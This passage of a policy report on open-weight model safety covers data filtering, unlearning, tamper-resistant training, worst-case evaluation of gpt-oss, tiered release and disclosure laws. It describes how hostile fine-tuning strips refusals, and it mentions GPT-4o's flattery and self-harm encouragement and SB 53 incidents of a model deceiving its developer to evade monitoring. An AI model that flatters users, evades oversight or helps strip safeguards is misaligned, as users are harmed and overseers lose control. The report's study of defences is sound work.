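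They also think that misuse of the largest models will be concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. This is a real obstacle, but, as they note, a person who has altered a model can pass it on to many others, who need enough computing power to run it but not the skill to alter it. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation.

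Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own harmless records and find that it now answers requests it used to refuse. Tse and colleagues list this as a risk of open-weight release because common, benign datasets have weakened refusals in experiments. Guardrails that survive fine-tuning would therefore help honest users as well as hinder criminals.

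### Filtering the pretraining data

Models learn most of what they know in pretraining, and later training doesn't easily erase it. Filtering is meant to avoid this problem by removing hazardous documents before pretraining. This is difficult because pretraining datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, and a filter that is too broad would also remove ordinary science.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested the idea on biology with a two-stage filter. A program first kept every document that contained fewer than two words from a list of specialised terms, which was about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then read the rest and separate hazardous material from ordinary biology. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training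 the main model.

The researchers then trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens contained more instructional and specialist text than the rest. The main comparison was between three versions:

- The baseline model saw the unfiltered data.
- For the strongly filtered model, the researchers discarded every document that the word list had flagged, without a second look. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase.
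- For the weakly filtered model, they did the same in the main phase but used the second stage in the final phase, where the share removed fell to 4.96%.

All three trained on the same number of tokens, so a difference between them could not come from one model having simply read less.

To measure the effect, the researchers used a public test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but they found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives.

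On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in subjects outside biology. When they tried to teach the missing material back, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. That is more than ten times the training that the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, like the hospital's, quickly undid the defences added later but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

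### What filtering did not prevent

A model can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if someone supplies it in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. A defence called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material, prevented this and worked well in combination with filtering. But every defence failed when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied the summaries.

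How much this weakness matters depends on the baseline used to measure marginal risk. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person who can find a document for the model could also read it without the model's help. But a model might explain a paper that the person could not understand. Human experts find and use technical sources better than novices do. Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models, in which case filtering would still reduce the help a model could give, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

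Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from pretraining data, and their models were sometimes easier to trick than models that had seen it. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago similarly warned in The Irish Times that removing dangerous material could leave a model "naive" about when someone is misusing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise scientific facts because they appear in a small share of documents. A willingness to insult people or go along with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere in the training data. This hypothesis fits both sets of results.

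The experiment has other limits. The models were small, weaker than other open models of their size, and not trained as chatbots. A multiple-choice score is only an indirect measure of a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. The researchers also tested their own defence, so the figure of 10,000 steps covers only the attacks they tried, and someone else might find a better one. They released the models, which lets others look for one.

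Ten thousand steps is also a small number in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to get. The test they used and its companion datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. But nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need.

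Evidence from larger models is mixed. OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues that found this filtering ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how, so it is hard to tell whether filtering is ineffective in general or only as OpenAI implemented it.

Filtering training data may work less well for cybersecurity than for biology. Fixing a software fault takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it, so removing that knowledge could make the model worse at ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. The question matters because the strongest recent evidence that open-weight models add risk, such as Epoch's study of GLM 5.3, concerns cyberattacks.

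### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

Many developers have already trained their models on unfiltered data and cannot afford to start again. Researchers are pursuing two ways to protect such models. Tamper-resistant training aims to make refusals survive later changes to the weights. In some versions, the developer imitates an attacker during safety training, checks whether the refusals hold, and adjusts the weights to make the next attempt harder. Unlearning aims to remove hazardous knowledge from the model.

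Most unlearning methods try to reduce a total of two terms:

total loss = λ₁ × forget loss + λ₂ × retain loss

The forget loss is high when the model still gives answers it should forget, and the retain loss is high when its other answers have changed. The researcher chooses the loss weights λ₁ and λ₂. Too much emphasis on forgetting makes the model less useful overall, and too little leaves the knowledge in place.

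It is also hard to tell whether a model has lost a fact or just stopped mentioning it. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked models about supposedly forgotten facts in up to 15 different wordings and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed to recall it every time. This raised the measured rate of recall by up to 43% compared with asking once, which means that earlier tests had overstated how well many unlearning methods worked.

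Their own method trains the model to reply "No idea" to questions about the target facts. The novelty is in how they measure the distance between the model's answer and that reply. Suppose the model initially gives a word of the reply a probability q. With the usual measure, called Kullback–Leibler divergence, the first push on the model's output has size 2(1 − q). With theirs, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it has size

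q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q)

If q is 1%, the usual push towards forgetting is about 1.98 and the researchers' is about 0.05. The retain loss exerts no push at the start because the model has not changed yet, so a large push towards forgetting can do damage that later training does not repair. Starting with a smaller push lets the researchers train for longer while keeping the model useful.

A model with about 3 billion weights recalled none of a set of obscure facts after this treatment, even under the strict test. Little of the knowledge returned when the researchers fine-tuned the model on other subjects, or when they taught it some of the forgotten facts and asked about the rest. The paper's title calls the forgetting "almost irreversible". That may be right for these facts and these attacks, but the researchers were testing their own method, and scattered trivia is easier to remove than a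 whole field of expertise.

Claims that a defence can withstand hostile fine-tuning have a poor record under outside testing. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best last for only several hundred steps. These figures aren't directly comparable, since one step can use many examples, but the outside tests do include methods designed specifically for tamper resistance. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

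One reason for the gap is that inventors usually train and test their defences against a few types of attack, and a defence that stops one type may fail against another. To compare defences on equal terms, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine threats. Five were versions of one Llama model with added defences, released by the inventors of those defences. The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model too damaged to be useful poses less danger.

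All 21 models failed, including the five with added defences, and the worst score for each was above 0.74. The result covers only refusals. Hossain and colleagues did not concentrate on defences that rely on missing knowledge, so their result does not contradict the findings on filtering. They also did not test the unlearning method of Singh and colleagues.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, still puts the limit of the best tamper-resistant unlearning at several hundred steps under outside testing. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel acknowledge such criticism but consider it far too early to dismiss these techniques and call for more investment in them. Better methods may well appear, but developers who publish weights now have to rely on existing ones.

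### What researchers still lack

Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Ten of them concern durability:

- Three are about training data. Researchers need to know which kinds of harm filtering prevents, how to filter across many languages, media and sizes of model, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that looks harmless.
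- Three are about training methods. They concern making unlearning last, replacing hazardous knowledge with false beliefs without side effects, and stopping a model from using hazardous documents that someone gives it.
- Four are about testing altered models, including which alterations a test should cover and how to check thousands of models at reasonable cost.

The remaining six concern staged release and tracing copies after release.

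O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen filtering by adding false statements about hazardous biology to the training data, but this gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models guess, and that the false statements were too disconnected to form a coherent wrong belief. Casper and colleagues know of no tamper-resistant defence for the problem of supplied documents.

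The paper also recommends that developers report more. It examines the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Documentation for six families mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two, and some of those passages were about later training rather than pretraining. None mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing how the model behaved after hostile fine-tuning.

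Casper and colleagues offer three possible explanations for when technical reports do not mention these techniques: few developers use them, developers use them without saying so, or effective techniques do not exist yet. Results from Hossain and colleagues make the third explanation plausible for tamper-resistant training. Commercial incentives probably contribute too, since a company pays for a defence that will only partly work, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Some major developers also discourage outside testing through legal terms or technical obstacles.

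### What a developer can truthfully claim

A developer can report how often its model, as released, refused harmful requests. This helps people who will run the model unchanged, and a warning to repeat the tests after any fine-tuning would make the report more useful. The developer cannot truthfully promise that the refusals will hold against someone determined to remove them. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make removing them more burdensome. A developer that claims tamper resistance should therefore state how much work it takes to remove the safeguards, which attacks were tested, and who did the testing.

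A developer that describes its filters and monitoring should name the service that runs them. If it blocks requests about weapons on its own website, it can say so, but listing this as a safety feature of the weights would mislead readers, because anyone can run the weights elsewhere.

Filtering the training data supports a stronger claim, because the model still lacks the filtered knowledge after someone downloads it. The developer could report which subject it filtered, how much data it removed, how the model then scored, and how much further training the gap in knowledge survived. Claiming that the model cannot help with biological weapons would be too strong even for the models in *Deep Ignorance*, because they could still use documents that someone supplied.

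If a model has dangerous knowledge, no current guardrail can justify releasing its weights on the assumption that the knowledge will stay out of reach. The developer would have to show that the model is not dangerous enough to matter even without its refusals. OpenAI made this kind of argument for gpt-oss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the company reported that versions it had deliberately altered did not reach its thresholds for high capability. The same report describes the real-world effectiveness of safeguards on open-weight models as a key gap in the evidence.

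Anyone with the weights can count refusals or test the model's knowledge of biology, but they usually have to take the developer's word for what it removed from the training data. Casper and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that could one day let a developer show that its training data excluded certain material, without revealing the rest of the data. Producing such a proof for a model trained on trillions of tokens currently takes far too much computation.

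## Testing an open-weight model before release

People can remove the refusals trained into an open-weight model, so before publishing the weights, a developer has to find out what the model could do without those refusals. Measuring how often the released version refuses harmful requests doesn't show this.

### Why a test of the released version understates the risk

Someone who downloads the weights can alter the model, connect it to tools such as a web browser, and let it attempt the same task hundreds of times with nobody watching. Each of these can make the model more dangerous than it looked in the developer's tests.

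In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report OpenAI's tests of its own model, gpt-oss, on long questions about creating biological threats. The version with its guardrails intact scored zero because it refused to answer, while an altered version scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%.

The same study shows why unlimited attempts matter. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of a set of professional hacking challenges. That many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention, but an attacker searching a downloaded copy of software for faults can keep trying in private.

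A test result also applies only to the model the developer tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model may pass while versions derived from it would fail, and that no mechanism ensures anyone tests those versions before people use them. Public repositories host millions of models, many of them altered copies of a fairly small number of originals.

The developer of a closed model can correct a mistake that its tests missed. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back to an earlier version in April 2025 after outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

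A worst-case evaluation is a test of what a capable recipient could make the model do. The developer first has to decide who this recipient is, including their skills, data and budget. If b stands for these resources, the quantity of interest is:

worst-case capability(b) = the highest capability of any version that someone with resources b could produce

Testers cannot try every version of a model, so their best result is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. A worst-case evaluation can therefore show that a model is dangerous, but a reassuring result may only mean that the testers missed something a better attacker would find.

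Tse and colleagues consider worst-case evaluation necessary before publishing weights. They want it to cover many kinds of alteration, including merging the model with others and compressing it to run on cheaper computers. They also conclude that outside auditors need full access to the weights and the model's internal workings, because questioning a finished chatbot cannot reveal what an altered copy would do.

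### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues asked how capable gpt-oss could become in biology and cybersecurity compared with existing models, and how easily someone could make it that capable. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They played the attacker, working on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

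The researchers compared the result with three open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful additional help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, since an attacker might trick the public version into answering.

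| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experts' own laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
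| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | Both failed without hints | Not compared |

In cybersecurity, the alterations made little difference. The model had never refused these tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches.

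Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what the best models could do. Their comparison with other open-weight models, if anything, overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss, because they didn't have the capacity to alter those models in the same way. An altered DeepSeek R1, for example, might have scored higher than the table shows.

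The absolute level of risk is less certain, and the tests probably understate it. The researchers acknowledge that they used few training examples and simple tools, so an attacker with more examples or better tools might have got further. They also used mostly harmless questions in place of real attacks.

OpenAI invited outside reviewers to criticise the method. One was METR (2025), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. OpenAI limited the scope to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. The reviewers initially saw a draft paper, a description of the data, and results from an altered version of o4-mini, another OpenAI model. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

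METR made 17 recommendations and considered six urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table shows eight. By METR's account, OpenAI carried out five of the urgent ones. For example, it reran the models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA because an earlier version had overestimated their performance. OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them.

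This omission matters because o3 was already close to the High level. It had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The altered gpt-oss also fell short of the experts on ProtocolQA, which supports OpenAI's conclusion, but outsiders cannot tell what score would have led the company to a different one. If a developer publishes its threshold before testing, outsiders can check that it did not adjust the threshold to suit the result.

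Citing safety concerns, OpenAI postponed the release of its two gpt-oss models, then published them in August 2025. They carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release the models.

The study is a reasonable precedent for how to test a model, but its reassuring results apply only to the models of 2025. No model the researchers evaluated then came close to the High level in cybersecurity, and gpt-oss could not get through a simple simulated network unaided. By October 2026, Epoch AI had found that the open-weight GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

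### How many developers test this way

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, an American research organisation, argues that developers mostly evaluate open-weight models with methods that were designed for closed models and fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights. It proposes "proportional evaluation" approaches instead, and checks 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against those numbered PE1 to PE4.

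Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none, so at most 17 met some but not all. This agrees with an earlier finding by Casper and colleagues that only one of ten prominent families came with a report of tests after hostile fine-tuning, although Stephen Casper worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent. The count also doesn't measure how dangerous each family is, and skipping these tests matters much less for a weak model than for one near the frontier.

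Developers do not share a standard for deciding when a model is safe to publish. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Even developers with a written safety framework may not show that they followed it. Meta, for instance, released the weights of Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own framework.

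### Staged and tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access that depend on the evidence for a model's safety. They expect full openness to remain appropriate for most models. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, they suggest more limited access:

- **Sandbox:** researchers and developers can run the model and experiment with it, but the system does not give them the raw weights.
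- **Verified download:** credentialed researchers receive the weights and must meet security requirements. UK Biobank, which holds health data on volunteers, already controls access to its records in a similar way.
- **Open release:** anyone can download the weights.

A developer can keep a model in one tier permanently or move it through the tiers as evidence accumulates, and can learn different things at each stage. A sandbox lets the developer see how people use the model, including in unexpected ways, while there is still time to change the safeguards or the release plan. It reveals little about altered versions unless users can alter the model inside it. Researchers with a verified download can alter the model themselves and run the worst-case evaluation that an open release needs. They can also leak the weights, so the developer should run its own worst-case evaluation before giving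 them copies.

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers should publish a model's weights only when credible evidence shows that its risks can be effectively mitigated. A model that exceeds the threshold stays in a restricted tier, and they accept that some future models may never be safe enough to leave it. They want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and testing methods with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They also recommend that these institutes use "safety cases", structured arguments that link precise safety claims to evidence.

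Applied to OpenAI's framework, this would mean stopping an open release if any altered version reached the High level. Since a worst-case evaluation gives only a lower bound on how capable an altered version could be, the developer should leave a margin by setting the cutoff somewhat below High. The margin should be wider if the developer has searched less thoroughly for dangerous versions.

Deciding how long each stage should last is also hard. NTIA cites an estimate that research into a system's effects on society takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Moonshot allowed only weeks for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so if a developer spends a year on careful stages, a rival may publish an equivalent model first.

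### The cost to small developers

Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that tiered access requires continued spending on infrastructure and monitoring. Testing also brings burdens, and *Science Policy Forum Paper*, from the security company Irregular, lists computing, development effort and disruption to deployment among them. Irregular's chief executive helped to write a paper on the subject. Few university laboratories could match the computing budget that OpenAI assumed an attacker would have.

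Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed systems and let other countries take the lead in open models. Requiring expensive testing for every open-weight model, regardless of capability, could have this effect.

*The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU law principle of proportionality, which could limit the burden of testing. A measure must be suitable, meaning at least somewhat effective at achieving a legitimate aim, and necessary, meaning that no equally effective alternative is less restrictive. Its burden must also not clearly outweigh its benefit.

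A million-dollar evaluation would probably fail the necessity requirement if the model is far weaker than ones that have already passed such tests, since a cheap comparison with them would give much the same information. The expense is easier to justify for a frontier model. OpenAI assumed that its attacker could not afford to build gpt-oss from scratch. If so, imitating the attacker costs less than making the model.

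Many small developers adapt existing models instead of training their own. A thorough worst-case evaluation by the original developer should already cover the modest changes that a small company can make, but it may not cover larger ones. METR noted that OpenAI's study left out a case in which a biology start-up does major retraining and then publishes the new weights. Such a company would need to test its own model, even if it had no harmful purpose.

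Governments could also pay for testing or carry it out themselves, which would help developers that lack the staff. The voluntary American programme for reviewing models before release would not currently provide this help, because it apparently excludes open-weight models (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

### When a comparable model is already public

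The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one may protect nobody, and testing it can seem pointless. Judging releases by their marginal risk had gained broad support by January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could do little after publishing the weights.

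The objection is strong if somebody has already done a worst-case evaluation of the older model, because the new developer could then run a few comparison tests and, if the results were similar, rely on the earlier work. But Paskov and colleagues' results suggest that most open-weight families have not been adequately evaluated, so in practice "comparable" often means only that two unaltered models score similarly on general tests.

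General benchmark scores can be misleading about a model's risks. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's updated open-weight model, R1, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July. They see a dangerous inconsistency between the two companies, but the benchmarks differed from Anthropic's risk tests, so they could not establish whether R1 was equally dangerous. That would have required testing whether R1 could help people make weapons.

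Two models with the same dangerous capabilities may still differ in how cheaply people can run or fine-tune them. Wallace and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their comparison, which used only test scores. They also want developers to consider absolute risk, because small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases.

Testing before release can be useful even when it doesn't change the decision to publish. Epoch's work led Mozilla to fix the fault behind GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox, but Z.ai had published the weights about two months before Epoch's report. An earlier test of this kind could have given Mozilla time to fix the fault before anyone could download the model.

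## What developers must disclose about safety

Safety disclosure is a developer's report of a model's risks, tests, safeguards or incidents to the public, a regulator or an auditor. A test result protects people only if it reaches someone who can act on it, as Mozilla did in the Firefox case.

A public report lets researchers and customers compare developers and dispute their claims, but it can't contain details that would help an attacker. A regulator can receive those details in confidence and may have the power to fine the developer. An auditor can examine internal records, but usually reports to the developer that hired it.

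Published weights cannot be recalled, so a safety report can change the decision to publish them only if it comes out before release. A report published on release day can still help a hospital choose between models, and reporting an incident quickly can warn others who might be harmed.

The table compares the main instruments on these points.

| Instrument | To the public | To a regulator | When | Required outside check |
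|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Training-data summary | Notice of the model; documentation on request; serious incidents | Before and after release | None routinely, but the Commission can test the model |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Summaries, where needed to manage risk | Full safety framework and model report | Before release and after incidents | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
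| California SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency report | Summaries of risks from internal use; critical incidents | By release, quarterly and after incidents | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework; transparency report | Critical incidents | By release and after incidents | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework; transparency report | Critical incidents | By release and after incidents | Annual audit from 2028 |
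| Model and system cards | The card | None | Usually at release | None |
| Seoul commitments | Safety framework | Details too sensitive to publish, as appropriate | No fixed schedule after the first framework | None |

The EU sends most safety information to a regulator, while the American states put more of it in public.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on "providers" of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that put such models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. The duties began to apply in August 2025, as Mougán and colleagues note. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

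Under Article 53, providers must document how they trained and tested their models, and show this documentation on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also give businesses that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers of some open-weight models are exempt from these two duties. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

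Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models with the most advanced capabilities, which could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The Commission can also designate less heavily trained models. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then:

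- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from intruders.

For an open-weight model, keeping thieves away from the weights matters only until the developer publishes them.

The Act doesn't require a provider to publish its risk assessments. A university biologist who wants to know how a model performed in tests on dangerous pathogens therefore depends on the company volunteering the result or another law making it public.

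Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. With open weights, a withdrawal order would stop official downloads but leave existing copies in use.

The Commission can also fine providers for intentional or negligent breaches, which include giving misleading answers and refusing access for an evaluation. The limit is:

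maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of annual worldwide turnover

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the percentage sets the limit for any larger company.

It is less clear how much testing the Commission can lawfully demand. EU law requires the burden to be proportionate, but Mougán and colleagues say regulators have little guidance on what this means for model evaluations, because nobody has developed methods for deciding it. Regulators have some discretion when the judgement depends on complex evidence that a court could not easily reassess.

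### The EU Code of Practice

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to give providers a recognised way to show that they meet the Act. Its transparency chapter supplies a standard form for the documentation that Article 53 requires. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under this chapter, a signatory writes a framework for judging and limiting risks, then sends the AI Office a report on each model explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Independent evaluators should normally also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find suitable evaluators.

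The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports, which the Act requires only "without undue delay." Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

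### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. That compute threshold is ten times the EU's. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates.

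Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to crimes such as murder or theft, by a model without meaningful human oversight;
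- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The second item leaves a gap for open weights. If criminals download a model and closely direct it during a cyberattack, they are providing human oversight, so on a plain reading the item would not cover even a billion-dollar attack.

The definition also contains its own version of marginal risk. It excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer may therefore point to a textbook that gives the same information, but not to a rival's published model.

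Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework on their websites and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from its internal use of models. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

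Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outsiders took part. Posting weights for download counts as deployment, because the law's definition includes making a model available for copying or modification. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count.

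Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

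- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

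Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company must publish its transparency report but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

The law also protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

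An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped this requirement in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that it applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendment in March 2026.

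The amendment brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. Legislators replaced a test based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act also omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections.

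New York kept a faster deadline for reporting incidents, and it is creating an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to run the system. The office can write further rules. Private citizens can't sue under the act, as the insurance publisher IRMI notes.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The transparency report it requires closely matches California's, and developers may also include the required facts in a model card. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all of them.

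The main new requirement in Illinois is that, from January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states. The news aggregator Particle News reports that the bill also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and effects on open-source work.

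| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Financial services office and Attorney General | Attorney General |

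### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws about the people who check AI companies. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system by January 2028 for choosing and regulating "independent verification organizations", which are bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Each will report every year to the agency and the legislature, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

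Developers do not have to take part in the framework, which the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An early draft offered participating developers substantial legal protection. If someone sued over an injury caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The digest of the enacted law contains no such presumption, so a company's main reasons to take part are now its reputation and its customers' wishes.

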